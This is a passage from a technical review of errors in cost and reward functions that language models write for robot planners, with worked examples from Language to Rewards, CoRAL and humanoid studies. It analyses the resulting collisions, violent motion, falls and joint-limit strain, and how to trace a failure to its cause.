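| Wrong stage condition | CoRAL: picking starts before the handle is clear of the table | Lifting earns nothing until a grasp test is passed |

### Omitted terms

The drawer cost that left out moving the hand to the handle is one example. Yu and colleagues also print a faucet cost with the same gap, which GPT-4 likewise wrote without first filling in the form. It consists of a single term, which measures how far the faucet is from fully open:

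$$c = 10\,(q_{\text{faucet}} - 1)^2$$

An omission like this usually prevents progress rather than leading to exploitation. While the hand is away from the handle, every candidate motion leaves the faucet closed and has a cost of 10 at each step. Predictive sampling finds no candidate with a lower cost unless a random variant strikes the handle within the horizon. MPPI would weight all its rollouts equally, so it would average 256 independent random disturbances, and that average is about a sixteenth the size of a single disturbance. The arm barely moves, so anyone watching can see that something is wrong.

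A robot can still complete its task when the cost leaves out a term that restrains it. In the earlier vase example, the arm reaches the cup even without a contact term, so a test that checks only whether it gets there would count pushing through the vase as a success. Success rates therefore reveal missing guidance much better than missing restraint, and we can learn little from the drawer and faucet cases about how often models leave out terms for force, speed or clearance.

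*HuGo* (2026) describes an omission of the second kind, although its language model writes a humanoid robot's control code rather than a cost. In a box-handling task, the code often moved the hands straight to grasp width without first making room around the box, so they swept against its sides. The model identified from the results that the box had been pushed off, but its feedback didn't connect this to how the arms approached, so its revisions never addressed the cause.

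### Prompts that encourage guesses and omissions

The prompts may explain some of these gaps. For the simulated hand, Yu and colleagues gave GPT-4 a form with lines for the palm's position, which objects should be close together, how far to rotate or lift them, and whether the drawer or faucet should be open. The form has no line for things to avoid. They also told the model not to include "additional details" and said the robot needn't do anything outside the plan, "such as stopping the robot".

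The prompts tell the model to assume that the robot can do anything and to guess missing values. If the prompt doesn't give an object's position or direction, the model should "use a number directly based on your best guess". Another rule forbids None, the Python value for a missing entry. The prompt for the four-legged robot contradicts this rule by also requiring None for either the torso's target location or its target speed. In the finished code, a guessed number looks like a known one, so a reader can't tell which targets to doubt.

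These rules are understandable, since a model that refuses or asks questions produces no program to run. Yu and colleagues compared their system with a version that lacked the form, but they didn't test prompts without these rules, so we don't know whether the rules made the costs worse.

The prompt that Cicek and colleagues used for CoRAL is more demanding. It requires terms for distance to the goal, control effort and elapsed time, plus terms for contact, alignment, and force or stability where relevant. It doesn't mention joint limits, speed, or objects the robot should leave alone. It also tells the model to include only what is relevant to the task, which could make the model less likely to add terms for them.

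### Unbalanced weights

Cicek and colleagues report two main failure modes in the costs that GPT-4o wrote, and the first is a severe imbalance between weights. In their example, the weight on distance to the target was 1,000 times the weight on losing contact, and the planner in effect ignored some of its objectives. Their sample cost, without its effort term, helps to show what such a ratio means:

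$$c = w_d\,d^2 + w_c\,[\text{no contact}]$$

Here $d$ is the object's distance from its target, and the bracket equals 1 when the robot has lost contact and 0 otherwise. For an object 0.3 metres from its target, weights of 1,000 and 1 make the distance term 90 and the lost-contact term 1, so knocking the object toward the target could have a lower total cost than pushing it steadily. With both weights set to 1, the distance term is 0.09, which is smaller than the lost-contact term. At this distance, the two terms are equal when the ratio of the weights is about 11 to 1.

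The researchers reduced the problem by having the model justify the relative importance of each term and keep the weights in a similar range, typically 0.1 to 10. Weights in that range can still differ by a factor of 100, and even similar weights don't guarantee similar costs, as the calculation above shows. The paper doesn't report how often the imbalance occurred before or after the change. The cost-writing prompt in the paper contains neither instruction, only one to "choose reasonable magnitudes".

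In another, less extreme case from CoRAL, the robot repeatedly failed to flip a box against a wall. After reviewing the failing cost, GPT-4o's diagnosis was that it penalized errors in the box's orientation too little and gave too little reward for wall contact and for raising the box. Cicek and colleagues call the diagnosis correct, but print only the explanation, not the weights before and after.

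A newer model made a related mistake in a reward for training a humanoid to walk. Je-Gal and colleagues print the reward, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote. Its positive part is

$$3.5\tanh(v)\,q_{\text{up}}\,q_{\text{head}} + 1.0\,q_{\text{up}} + 0.8\,q_{\text{head}} + 0.5\,q_{\text{height}}$$

where $v$ is forward speed and the three $q$ values score upright posture, heading and height. Suppose that each score runs from 0 to 1. A robot that stands perfectly still earns 2.3. A robot that walks at 1 metre per second but manages only 0.5 for posture and heading earns about 2.07, even before the penalties for hopping and falling. Perfect walking would earn almost 5, but a robot that is still learning has to pass through clumsy walking first. An online optimizer could get stuck in the same way if it found only clumsy steps within its horizon.

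### Wrong targets and signs

In a demonstration by Yu and colleagues, a language model probably gave an online optimizer the wrong target. A user asked a four-legged robot, already standing on two feet, to do a moonwalk. The user then explained that a moonwalk means walking backward while the feet swing as if moving forward, and told the model to correct its answer. The model's first version had apparently set one of those directions wrong. The user could see the mistake and fix it because the robot was simulated and the motion harmless.

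In the training rewards, the clearest case involves two ways of measuring speed. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote a reward for a four-legged simulated robot called Ant, using GPT-5.2. The reward was for speed along a fixed direction in the world, but the robot's observations gave speed relative to its own body. Je-Gal and colleagues found no instruction for converting one into the other, so the program could use the second as if it were the first. For a robot that runs straight ahead at speed $v_{\text{body}}$ after turning by an angle $\psi$, the two are related by

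$$v_{\text{world}} = v_{\text{body}}\cos\psi$$

After a turn of 60 degrees, a robot running at 1 metre per second moves in the intended direction at only 0.5 metres per second, but the faulty reward would still count the full 1 metre per second. After a half turn, the robot would earn the full speed reward for running back the way it came. A separate heading term would drop to zero but would not become a penalty.

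Heights can have the same problem. In several rewards for lifting an object, the attempt ended if the object's height fell below a fixed threshold, which was −0.05 in one run, 0.25 in another and 0.32 in a third. It wasn't always clear from the rewards whether height was measured from the floor, the table or something else. If it was measured from the table, a threshold of 0.25 metres would end the attempt before the robot could move.

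None of these studies reports a term with a plainly reversed sign, such as a cost that falls as the robot moves away from its goal. Some systems make this mistake difficult. Language to Rewards allows only nonnegative weights, and each of its terms is smallest when the error is zero. *Learning to Probe LLM-Guided Controllers for Hallucinations via Conformally Regularized Prompt Sampling* (Wei, Ornik and Tsukamoto, 2026) has a language model choose seven weights for an MPC planner and treats any response with a negative weight as invalid. CoRAL has no such protection. Its functions express rewards as negative costs, so the model has to get every sign right.

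### Wrong conditions for the next stage

CoRAL's other main failure mode concerns tasks with several stages, such as pushing the cutting board to the edge of the table and then picking it up. Cicek and colleagues give this example of an incomplete condition for switching from pushing to picking:

$$d_{\text{edge}} > \tau$$

Here $d_{\text{edge}}$ is how far the edge of the board extends past the edge of the table, and $\tau$ is a small threshold. If the threshold is 1 centimetre, the robot starts to pick when only a centimetre of board is exposed, and the gripper moves in without enough room. The measured edge may also be on a different part of the board from the handle. The corrected condition is

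$$d_{\text{handle}} > \tau_{\text{grasp}} \quad\text{and}\quad \lVert \dot{x}_{\text{board}} \rVert < \epsilon_v$$

It measures the overhang of the part that the robot will grasp, requires enough overhang for a grasp, and waits until the board has almost stopped moving. Even this version sets no upper limit on the overhang, so a board that had slid too far but still balanced on the edge would pass the test.

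Cicek and colleagues report that "structural errors" of this kind occurred in fewer than 10 percent of trials and did more damage than small errors in the weights. They do not specify which trials they counted, and their wording leaves it unclear whether the figure also covers severely unbalanced weights. If they counted the 60 main simulated trials, at most five had such errors. All five could have been among the 20 trials of the two tasks they name as examples, which would make the rate for those tasks 25 percent.

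A condition can also be too strict. In the lifting rewards that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote, raising the object added no reward until a yes-or-no test detected a grasp, so until then the lifting term was as flat as the faucet cost. A separate term rewarded grasping, but it checked only whether the gripper was within 10 centimetres of the right place and open by about 4 centimetres. As Je-Gal and colleagues print it, this term would give full reward to a gripper that hovered near the object without touching it. They criticize the delay in the lifting reward but don't report any hovering.

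### CoRAL's cutting-board cost, line by line

Cicek and colleagues print the complete cost for the cutting board, so we can check it for mistakes that nobody has reported. This analysis is based on the code, not on failed trials. The cost multiplies the picking terms by the readiness score described earlier, $r$, and the pushing terms by $1-r$.

| What the term measures | Effect on the cost | Stage |
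|---|---|---|
| Gripper's distance from the pushing point | +12 per metre | Push |
| Handle's overhang | Up to −18 | Push |
| Lost contact | +22 | Push |
| Board's drift away from the line of the push | +10 per metre | Push |
| Board's rotation | +8 per radian | Push |
| Gripper's distance from the picking point | +20 per metre | Pick |
| Gripper's misalignment with the handle | +28 per radian | Pick |
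| Board's height above its start | −32 per metre | Pick |
| Squared size of the last action | +0.001 per unit | Both |
| Number of steps so far | +0.01 per step | Both |

The overhang reward stops growing once the handle sticks out far enough, but the lifting reward has no such cap. Suppose that $r$ is 1, the picking point stays where it was on the table, and the gripper raises the board straight up from it. For each metre of height, the lifting reward lowers the total cost by 32 and the penalty for leaving the picking point raises it by 20, so the total keeps falling by 12 per metre. If the picking point moves with the board, the total falls by the full 32 per metre. Either way, the lowest-cost height is the highest one the arm can reach, and the function has no term that keeps the joints away from their limits. Trials may end before the arm gets that far.

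Other written objectives avoid this. Language to Rewards penalizes the squared difference from a target height, so it penalizes lifting too high as much as lifting too low. The training reward from Claude Sonnet 4.6 uses $\tanh(h/0.06)$, which levels off, reaching 76 percent of its maximum at a height of 6 centimetres and 96 percent at 12. Capping the height at 15 centimetres in CoRAL's function would be enough to avoid the problem.

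Another flaw is that the lifting term doesn't check for a grasp, although a comment in the code describes it as a reward for lifting after one. If the gripper pressed down on the overhanging handle, the board would pivot on the table edge and its center would rise. With the center 10 centimetres inside the edge, a tilt of 20 degrees raises it by 3.4 centimetres and earns a reward of about 1.1. If the gripper presses 6 centimetres beyond the edge, it moves down by 2 centimetres, which reduces the total by about 0.4. The penalty for rotating the board has faded out by then, because it belongs to the pushing stage. Properly lifting the board by 10 centimetres would earn slightly more, so the tilt matters mainly if the planner can't find a good grasp.

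Missing data can switch off some of the terms without causing an error. The contact flag defaults to true, so if it is missing, the function assumes contact and never adds the penalty of 22. If the desired gripper orientation is missing, the function skips the alignment term. If the picking point is missing, the function uses the center of the board, which sends the gripper to the wrong place. A comment in the code calls some other default values "safe defaults", presumably because they keep the program from crashing. If the contact flag defaulted to false, a missing flag would at least show up as a high cost.

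The last two terms in the table have very little effect. At any given step, the step count is the same in every rollout, so it raises all their costs equally and cannot change which rollout has the lowest cost. The effort term, as calculated earlier, is too small to restrain the arm. No term measures the arm's speed. The board's speed $v$ affects the cost only through the readiness score, part of which shrinks as $e^{-3v}$ and falls to 0.22 at half a metre per second. This discourages jerking the board upward, but not swinging the arm quickly while the board lies still.

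### Tests with newer models

Apparently no one has measured how often a current model makes each of these mistakes when it writes a cost for an online optimizer. Lu and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol with an online optimizer, but their success counts don't show which mistakes the failed costs contained. The other 2026 studies address related questions.

Je-Gal and colleagues had several systems set up complete training problems, including the robot's observations and actions, the reward, and the rules for ending an attempt. On the four harder of their five tasks, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, produced code that ran in 37 of 40 attempts. It set up the problem correctly in only 5 of them, and the trained robot did the task in 3. Codex with GPT-5.2 produced code that ran in 22 attempts, with a correct setup in 9 and a robot that did the task in 7. So running code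 is poor evidence that its objective is right. But these counts cover the whole setup, so they don't give an error rate for rewards alone.

The procedure the model followed made a large difference. The researchers' own system, also based on GPT-5.2, works through the goal, variables and constraints in order before writing the reward, and checks doubtful steps against a checklist. It set up the problem correctly in 38 of 40 attempts, and the trained robot succeeded in 26. But the corrections also introduced mistakes. In an audit of 60 corrections, the model fixed 130 of 204 checklist violations and broke 30 of the 216 items that had been right.

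More detailed instructions didn't always help. Codex set up the humanoid problem correctly in 1 of 10 attempts when given a detailed description of the task, and in 7 of 10 when given a shorter, vaguer one. Je-Gal and colleagues suggest that the shorter text let the system rely on general knowledge about walking. Ten attempts is a small sample, though, and Claude Code never succeeded with either description.

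*M³P-R1* (2026) found nearly the opposite pattern in a language model that writes motion-planning problems for a mathematical solver. Of the model's failures, 42 percent were programs that would not run, and 90 percent occurred before the solver had produced a valid trajectory. Only a small fraction came from misunderstanding the task. The model was trained specifically for this job, which may explain part of the difference.

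In the study by Wei and colleagues, the language model chose only the weights, and the terms were fixed. They call both invalid responses and valid weights that make the robot perform badly "control-relevant hallucinations". Using tests on drones and legged robots, they trained a second program to predict from the prompt alone how well the resulting controller would perform, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the single-robot tests, the best version explained about 21 percent of the variation in scores, and its typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.27 for always guessing the average. The only language model they name is Llama-3.2-1B, which is very small, and they don't report how often each kind of bad response occurred.

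*Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026) tested a much stronger model, Anthropic's Fable, on a related task. Ten separate Fable agents had to repair a faulty neural network that steers a tractor. They had to change the network's weights directly, without running a simulation. All ten attributed the fault to a delay between the steering command and the movement of the wheels, but only two of their repairs worked, and three made the steering worse. When the model could test its changes in simulation, it repaired the network.

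## Which harmful motions result, and what has been seen on robots?

A bad cost can cause unintended contact, violent or jerky motion, falls, or strain against joint limits. Most of the evidence comes from simulation. The best-documented case is violent motion in Language to Rewards, where the planner found maneuvers that a physical arm could not perform. The engineers penalized speed for the hardware tests. Yu et al. and Cicek et al. both ran costs written by a language model on physical arms, and neither group describes a broken robot or an injury.

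| Motion | Missing or weak term | What the optimizer gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended contact | Contact, force, or the movement of other objects | A shorter path | Collisions with hand-written costs; inferred for costs from a language model |
| Violent motion | Speed, acceleration or effort | Earlier arrival at the target | Simulation, with costs from a language model |
| Fall | Balance and posture | Faster progress until the robot goes down | Simulation, with a hand-written reward |
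| Strain against a joint limit | Load on the joint's stop | A posture that takes little motor effort | Inferred |

### Unintended contact

The only contact term in CoRAL's cutting-board cost encourages contact during the push. Nothing penalizes the arm for hitting the table or a nearby object. If a cup stands between the gripper and the board, pushing through it has a lower cost than going around whenever the way around takes longer. The damage depends on the arm's speed and on what it hits. Such a collision could tip over an empty cup or trap someone's fingers against the table.

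The function also has no term for force, although GPT-4o can apparently write one when the task calls for it. In another of CoRAL's tasks, the robot had to push an object with a constant force of about 5 newtons, and the researchers gave GPT-4o the target range. The physical arm succeeded in 9 of 10 trials, and the force stayed within the range in the one trial for which Cicek and colleagues print a force record. The cutting-board instruction only tells the robot to push the board until the handle is off the table and then pick it up. A person would assume that the robot should not crush the handle, but the cost does not include that requirement.

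A poorly guided search can also send the arm through parts of the workspace it doesn't need to enter. Besides writing the cost, CoRAL's language model normally proposes a region of the object to touch, and the planner adds a term that draws the gripper toward a point in that region. When Cicek and colleagues removed this guidance in a simulated task where the robot flips a box against a wall, the gripper traveled 3.69 metres instead of 1.33 and took 199 control steps instead of 32. At the planner's usual 10 steps per second, that is about 20 seconds instead of 3. The researchers call the unguided path chaotic, but they don't report that it hit anything. In a cluttered kitchen, a path almost three times as long would give the arm more chances to hit something.

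Some objects may be missing from the rollouts. In the hardware tests of Language to Rewards, a vision program found the object of interest in the camera image, fitted a box around it, and passed the box to the simulator. A printed marker gave the table's position. If the vision program overlooked a glass, the planner would simulate the arm moving through empty space where the glass stood, and even a cost function with a large contact penalty would give that path a low value.

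Sometimes following a user's instruction literally would make the robot touch a person. *Hey Robot! Personalizing Robot Navigation through Model Predictive Control* (2024) uses a language model to adapt an MPC planner to a user's requests. One of its test prompts is "Minimize the distance to the closest human." A cost based only on that sentence would be lowest when the robot was against the person's body. The researchers avoided this by making human avoidance a hard constraint, which limits how close the robot can get.

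We don't know how often costs from a language model have caused unwanted contact on hardware. CoRAL's physical arm failed in 14 of 60 trials: six with the cutting board, four flipping a box against the wall, three flipping a box without the wall, and one pushing with constant force. The published counts don't separate collisions from slips and missed grasps. A trial also counted as a success if the arm bumped into something but still finished the task.

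### Violent motion and the Language to Rewards hardware tests

A cost that measures only where things end up favors getting them there quickly, because the optimizer lowers the total cost by spending fewer time steps far from the target, as the earlier comparison of a fast and a smooth reach showed. A real arm moving fast hits harder, can throw what it is holding, and puts more load on its gears.

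After seeing such maneuvers in simulation, Yu and colleagues wrote their extra term by hand for the tests on a physical mobile robot with an arm. GPT-4's program for lifting an apple calls one function to bring the gripper to the apple, another to set the apple's target height to 0.5 metres, and a third to switch on the hand-written term.

With $p$ for position, $q$ for the arm's joint angles and a dot for rate of change, the term is

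$$r = 3\,[\dot p_{\text{hand}}]_{\text{fast}} + [\dot q]_{\text{fast}} + 0.05\,\dot p_{\text{obj}} + 0.1\,[\dot p_{\text{hand}} - \dot p_{\text{obj}}]_{\text{near}} + 0.4\,(g - g^*)$$

The square brackets switch terms on or off. A quantity marked "fast" counts only above a threshold, and one marked "near" counts only when the hand is within 0.1 metres of the object. The gripper opening $g$ ranges from 0 (closed) to 1 (open). Its target $g^*$ is 1 when the hand is away from the object and 0 when it is close.

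The sum mixes different kinds of quantities, such as the three components of the hand's velocity and the speeds of all the joints. It makes most sense as a list of residuals that the planner squares separately. Read that way, with an overall weight of 1 and speeds in metres and radians per second, the parts contribute as follows.

| Part | When it counts | What it encourages | Example of added cost |
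|---|---|---|---|
| Hand velocity | Above 0.3 m/s | A slow hand | 2.25 at 0.5 m/s |
| Joint velocity | Above 0.7 rad/s for all joints combined | Slow joints | 1 at 1 rad/s |
| Object velocity | Always | Slow objects | 0.0025 at 1 m/s |
| Hand velocity minus object velocity | Within 0.1 m of the object | An object that moves with the hand | 0.01 at a difference of 1 m/s |
| Gripper error | Always | An open gripper on approach and a closed one at the object | 0.16 if the gripper is fully closed too early |

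The penalty on hand speed is zero at 0.3 metres per second and jumps to 0.81 just above that, because the formula counts the whole speed, not just the excess. The cost therefore strongly favours plans that keep the hand just below this threshold. The object terms are far weaker. An apple flying at 2 metres per second adds only 0.01, so the formula discourages throwing mainly by penalizing fast hand motion.

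The whole term is still a soft penalty. A hand moving at 0.5 metres per second adds 2.25 to the cost at each time step, while an apple half a metre below its target height adds 2.5. The planner can therefore exceed the threshold if doing so lifts the apple soon enough. A hard speed limit would prevent this.

The term was meant partly to prevent jerky motion, but it doesn't measure acceleration or jerk. If the hand moves at 0.29 metres per second and reverses direction in a twentieth of a second, its average acceleration is 11.6 m/s², more than that of a falling object, but the hand-speed penalty remains zero. The joint-speed penalty could also remain zero if the joints stayed under their own threshold.

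With the speed penalty switched on, the arm picked up an apple in 7 of 10 attempts, picked up a Rubik's cube in 7 of 10, and opened a drawer in 8 of 10. Yu and colleagues don't describe what happened in the eight failed attempts. They also don't report running the arm without the penalty, so we can't tell from these tests how much violent motion it prevented or what damage that motion would have done. The published program switches the penalty on with a separate line, so a program without that line would presumably have run with no speed penalty.

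Hand-written objectives can cause unnecessary motion too. In *MuJoCo MPC for Humanoid Control*, Meser, Bhatt and colleagues (2024) used the same planning package as Language to Rewards to control a simulated Unitree H1, a full-size humanoid robot. They compared the rewards from HumanoidBench, a set of test tasks, with their own versions, which added terms for posture and effort. When the robot only had to stand, its average squared joint velocity was 1.49 with the original reward and 0.01 with the extended one. The square roots of these averages give typical joint speeds of about 1.2 and 0.1 radians per second.

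The difference was much smaller in the other two tasks, 1.67 against 1.45 for walking and 1.66 against 1.60 for pushing a box. Those tasks require a lot of movement, so average joint speed may not distinguish useful motion from wasted motion.

Engineers have long written terms against this kind of motion. *Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) gives the cost used to train a four-legged robot to get up after a fall. It penalizes motor torque, joint speeds above 8 radians per second, joint acceleration, lack of smoothness, slipping feet, impacts on the body, and contact between the robot's own parts. Language to Rewards gives GPT-4 none of these terms for its four-legged robot. If a user asked that robot to land softly, GPT-4 could at best set a different target for its height, posture or speed.

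### The moonwalk needed motors that were too strong

The four-legged robot's moonwalk, mentioned earlier as a probable case of a wrong target, also depended on an error in the simulator. In GPT-4's first version, the torso moved backward at 0.2 metres per second and the feet also swung backward. After the user's correction, the feet swung forward while the torso moved backward at 0.5 metres per second, and the simulated robot performed the move on its hind legs.

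According to a note in *language to reward 2023*, Google DeepMind's code repository for the project, the researchers produced the moonwalk on an older model of the robot with "unrealistically strong actuators", meaning motors that could push harder than they should. The moonwalk is not possible on the model released with the code.

The moonwalk came from an error in the simulator, which allowed motions that a real robot can't make. The optimizer used those motions to lower the cost, but it wasn't exploiting a flawed cost, because the corrected cost described what the user wanted and the resulting motion matched it. In the notation used earlier, the written cost $C$ and the person's own cost $C^*$ are both lower for a moonwalk than for standing still.

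Suppose a step needs 40 newton-metres of torque at the knee. The real motor can supply only 25, but the simulated one can supply 50. In every rollout, the robot stays on its feet, so the planner chooses the step, but a real knee would give way. A more accurate cost would not help, because the best moonwalk by the user's standard would need the same torque. Correcting the simulated motor rules out the motion without changing the cost.

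The fast arm maneuvers are a less clear case. The simulator again allowed motions that the hardware couldn't perform, but the cost was also incomplete, since many people would object to an arm flinging an apple upward even if the arm were strong enough. Yu and colleagues addressed both problems by adding the speed term. This slows the arm in most situations but doesn't correct the simulator, and a slow motion can still need more torque than a real motor has.

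### Falls

A walking robot has to keep its balance while doing whatever else the cost specifies. In Language to Rewards, the prompt for the four-legged robot instructs GPT-4 to assume that a good low-level controller handles balance. But the motion controller in that system is the planner, which only optimizes the cost that GPT-4 has just written. The robot balances if the terms for torso height and tilt happen to require an upright posture, and the paper describes nothing else that keeps it upright.

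One of the costs that GPT-4 wrote without first filling in the form shows how the targets themselves can invite a fall. The instruction was to stand on two back feet like a human. The model set the torso height to 0.6 metres, twice the height of the robot on four feet, but it also set the pitch to zero, so the torso should stay level. Both front feet should be 0.3 metres in the air. Using the default weights, we can work out what the optimizer would gain from each part:

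- Raising both front feet to their targets saves up to 2 × 2 × 0.3² = 0.36.
- Raising the torso to its target saves 1 × 0.3² = 0.09.
- Rearing up to a vertical posture adds 0.6 × 1.57², or about 1.48.

The motion that minimizes the cost is therefore to lift the front feet and keep the torso roughly level. A robot in that posture tips forward unless its back feet are under its center of mass. Yu and colleagues print this program among samples that include both successes and failures, but they don't say whether it succeeded or describe the motion, so the fall is an inference. They report that standing on two feet varied more from run to run than most tasks, even when the cost was right. Their success rates don't distinguish between a robot that fell and one that never stood up.

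The closest direct evidence comes from the simulated humanoid. Meser and colleagues ran the original HumanoidBench reward for pushing a box, which put all the emphasis on getting the box to its target quickly. The robot threw itself into what the paper calls "unrecoverable postures". The benchmark stopped the simulation as soon as the box arrived, so the postures did not lower the score. But when the researchers set a new target for the box, the robot could not push it again from its posture.

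Walking had the same problem. The robot scored fairly well in the standard 2-second test, but when Meser and colleagues let the simulation continue, the median reward over six runs dropped almost to zero, presumably because the robot had fallen. With their extended reward, the median stayed at the maximum of 1.

The researchers attribute the lack of balance at the end partly to the short tests. That explanation fits a policy trained on 2-second episodes better than it fits an online planner, which replans without needing to know when the test will stop. A short horizon is probably more important here. For walking, the planner looked only 0.35 seconds ahead, and a tall robot takes longer than that to fall. If we treat the robot as a rigid pole of negligible weight with its mass at height $\ell$, a small lean $\theta_0$ grows as

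$$\theta(t) = \theta_0 \cosh\!\left(t\sqrt{g/\ell}\right)$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. For a mass 1 metre above the ground and a starting lean of 3 degrees, the lean is only 5 degrees after 0.35 seconds, but about 34 degrees after a full second. A planner that looks 0.35 seconds ahead sees a lean that has grown by 2 degrees. If stepping faster lowers the cost by more than those 2 degrees add, the planner steps faster, and by the time the fall appears within the horizon it may be too late to prevent it.

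Lack of computing time was probably not the cause, because the planner took about 1,484 seconds on a laptop to compute 8 seconds of walking, 186 times longer than a robot would have. Meser and colleagues changed the reward, adding terms for the height of the head, the height of the pelvis above the feet, and the position of the center of mass relative to the feet. Other terms covered the speed of the center of mass, the direction the robot faced, deviation from a normal posture, and the size of the control signal. Such terms respond to a lean well before the robot hits the ground, so they can influence a planner with a short horizon.

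Penalizing only the fall would create a different problem, because a robot that never moves rarely falls. *Closing the Loop on the Poppy Humanoid* (2026) takes this into account in a cost for a small humanoid with a linear-quadratic controller, which calculates corrections to a planned walk from a cost made of squared errors. The researchers fitted the weights to recorded runs, some of which ended in falls. At each point $n$ along the walk, a matrix $C_n$ holds the weights on errors in the robot's state and in its motor commands. The fitting procedure solves

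$$\min_C \sum_n \lVert C_n - I \rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar c_{\text{fall}} > \bar c_{\text{success}}$$

for every recorded fall and every successful run. Here $\bar c$ is a run's average cost per unit of time, and $I$ is the identity matrix, which gives every error the same weight. The constraint makes the falls more costly than the successes. Keeping the weights close to equal encourages the robot to follow the planned walk, and so prevents it from simply standing in place.

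The designer of a written cost could easily overlook another reason to average errors over time. A fall often ends a run early, so if the cost added up errors without dividing by time, a robot that fell after one second could have a lower total than one that walked imperfectly for ten.

A fall can damage the robot as well as whatever it lands on. *SafeFall* (2025) tested a system for predicting and softening falls on a physical Unitree G1 humanoid. The paper describes falls as inevitable in real use and says they can cause catastrophic hardware damage, repair costs and lost development time. It addresses falls during locomotion in general, not falls caused by a cost function that a language model wrote.

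Evidence that combines a language model, an online planner and a physical legged robot is harder to find. In the legged-robot tests described earlier, Wei and colleagues scored overall performance but didn't report the number of falls. In *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 propose formal requirements for a four-legged robot's gait. The researchers set the numbers in these requirements from expert demonstrations, discard requirements that the experts regularly violated, and turn the rest into a reward. They use the reward to train a policy in simulation and haven't yet tested the policy on a physical robot. The simulated humanoid therefore remains the best available case, although people wrote its reward.

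### Strain against joint limits

Most robot joints can turn only so far before they reach a mechanical stop. A simulated joint has a stop too, but the load on it may not appear anywhere in the cost. MuJoCo's *Computation*, a chapter of the simulator's documentation, gives the equation of motion that governs every rollout in MuJoCo:

$$M\dot v + c = \tau + J^{\mathsf T} f$$

On the left, $M\dot v$ is inertia times acceleration, and $c$ (not the cost) is the sum of gravity and the forces that arise from the motion itself. On the right, $\tau$ is the applied force, including force from the motors, and $J^{\mathsf T} f$ is the force from constraints, converted to act on the joints. MuJoCo treats a joint limit as one of these constraints and handles it like a contact without friction. The limit starts to push back when the joint comes within a set margin of it.

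An effort term usually penalizes the motors' share, $\tau$, or the commands that produce it. Unless the cost also includes $f$, which is a separate quantity, the stop can carry any load without adding to the cost.

If an arm is at rest and its weight pulls one joint toward its stop with a torque of 20 newton-metres, the motor and the stop must together supply 20 newton-metres in the opposite direction, because nothing is accelerating. The table compares three ways to supply that torque, using invented numbers.

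| Posture | Motor torque (N·m) | Load on the stop (N·m) | Squared motor torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held just short of the stop | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Resting on the stop | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Motor pushing into the stop | −10 | 30 | 100 |

If the cost penalizes squared motor torque, resting on the stop has the lowest cost of the three. Even pushing into the stop has a quarter of the effort cost of holding the arm in free space. So the term engineers usually add to prevent violent motion can favor straining against a joint limit. A larger effort weight would favor the stop more strongly.

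CoRAL's effort term wouldn't reflect the load either, for a different reason. Each action its planner chooses is a small change in the gripper's target position and orientation, not a motor torque, and the effort term penalizes only the size of that change. If a joint has reached its stop and the target is a few centimetres beyond it, the spring-like control layer will keep pulling the arm toward the target. The load on the joint can then be high even when the latest action, and therefore the effort cost, is close to zero. As calculated earlier, the uncapped reward for lifting the cutting board favors sending the arm that far.

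The speed term from the Language to Rewards hardware tests has a similar gap. An arm pressed motionless against a stop has zero hand and joint speed, so the parts of the term that depend on those speeds are also zero.

Some hand-written costs discourage this indirectly. The cost for training a four-legged robot to get up includes target hip and knee angles, which count once the body is close to upright. Meser and colleagues penalize departures from a normal posture. A more direct term would add cost when a joint comes within some distance of its limit. MuJoCo calculates that distance and stores the constraint force, so a cost written by the language model could use either if the programmers made them available to the model.

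A simulated joint stop can carry a load for hours without wearing out. On a physical robot, the load passes through the gears, bearings and frame, and a motor that keeps pushing against a stop heats up. Some robots shut down when a joint reaches its limit, which protects the hardware but can leave the arm holding a heavy object in midair. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Cicek and colleagues report the loads on their arms' joint stops, so the evidence for this kind of harm comes only from the cost formulas and the simulator's physics.

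## How can a failure be traced to the cost and not to something else?

A robot arm may knock over a vase for several reasons, each of which needs a different fix. The cost may be flawed, the planner's simulator may have used the wrong mass or friction, the camera may have given the wrong position for the vase, or the search may have missed a better motion.

### One collision, four possible causes

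In the earlier vase example, the straight path costs 10 plus a penalty for each of three steps in contact, and the detour costs 16. Suppose the arm takes the straight path and hits the vase. An engineer with good logs can compare the planner's predicted cost with the cost recalculated after the collision, first from the robot's sensors and then from the objects' true positions.

| Cause | Penalty per step | Predicted cost | Cost from the robot's sensors | Cost from true positions |
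|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong cost | 1 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Failed search | 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong physics model | 5 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| Wrong perception | 5 | 10 | 10 | 25 |

If the cost is wrong, the straight path has a lower cost than the detour in every calculation, so exploitation shows up as a low stated cost with a bad outcome. If the search failed, the planner chose a motion with a cost of 25 when one with a cost of 16 was available. If the physics model is wrong, the simulated arm clears the vase but the real one sags into it, so the cost calculated after the motion is much higher than the cost predicted before it.

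A perception error can look like exploitation. If the camera misses the vase both before and after the collision, the robot's own logs show a low cost and nothing unexpected. Only an independent measurement of the scene can distinguish this case from a wrong cost.

Comparing the robot's motion with the detour is a standard test in machine learning. The computer scientist Andrew Ng, in *Advice for applying Machine Learning*, explains it for programs that maximize a score. In terms of costs, let $a$ be the robot's motion and $b$ a motion that people prefer:

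$$C(b) < C(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the search failed}, \qquad C(b) \ge C(a) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the cost is wrong}$$

Ng also describes a helicopter whose computer controller flies much worse than a human pilot. The fault could be in the simulator, the cost or the learning algorithm, and the pilot's flight can serve as $b$. For a robot arm, a person could guide the arm through the task by hand and compute the cost of the recorded motion. By this test, the search failed in the thrown-box experiment described earlier, because braking had a lower cost than the collisions.

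If the preferred motion has the lower cost, the search certainly failed to find it, but the test doesn't rule out a flaw in the cost that a better search would exploit.

### Testing the physics and the search

*Beyond One-Step Accuracy* (2026) uses the jump in cost to detect a wrong physics model. Its planner repeatedly samples motions and concentrates on the cheapest ones, a method called CEM, inside a simulator learned from data. The researchers compared the cost predicted just before execution, $\hat c$, with the cost at the next planning call, $c$, after the robot had observed the result. They counted a failure as a mismatch if

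$$\frac{c}{\hat c} > 5$$

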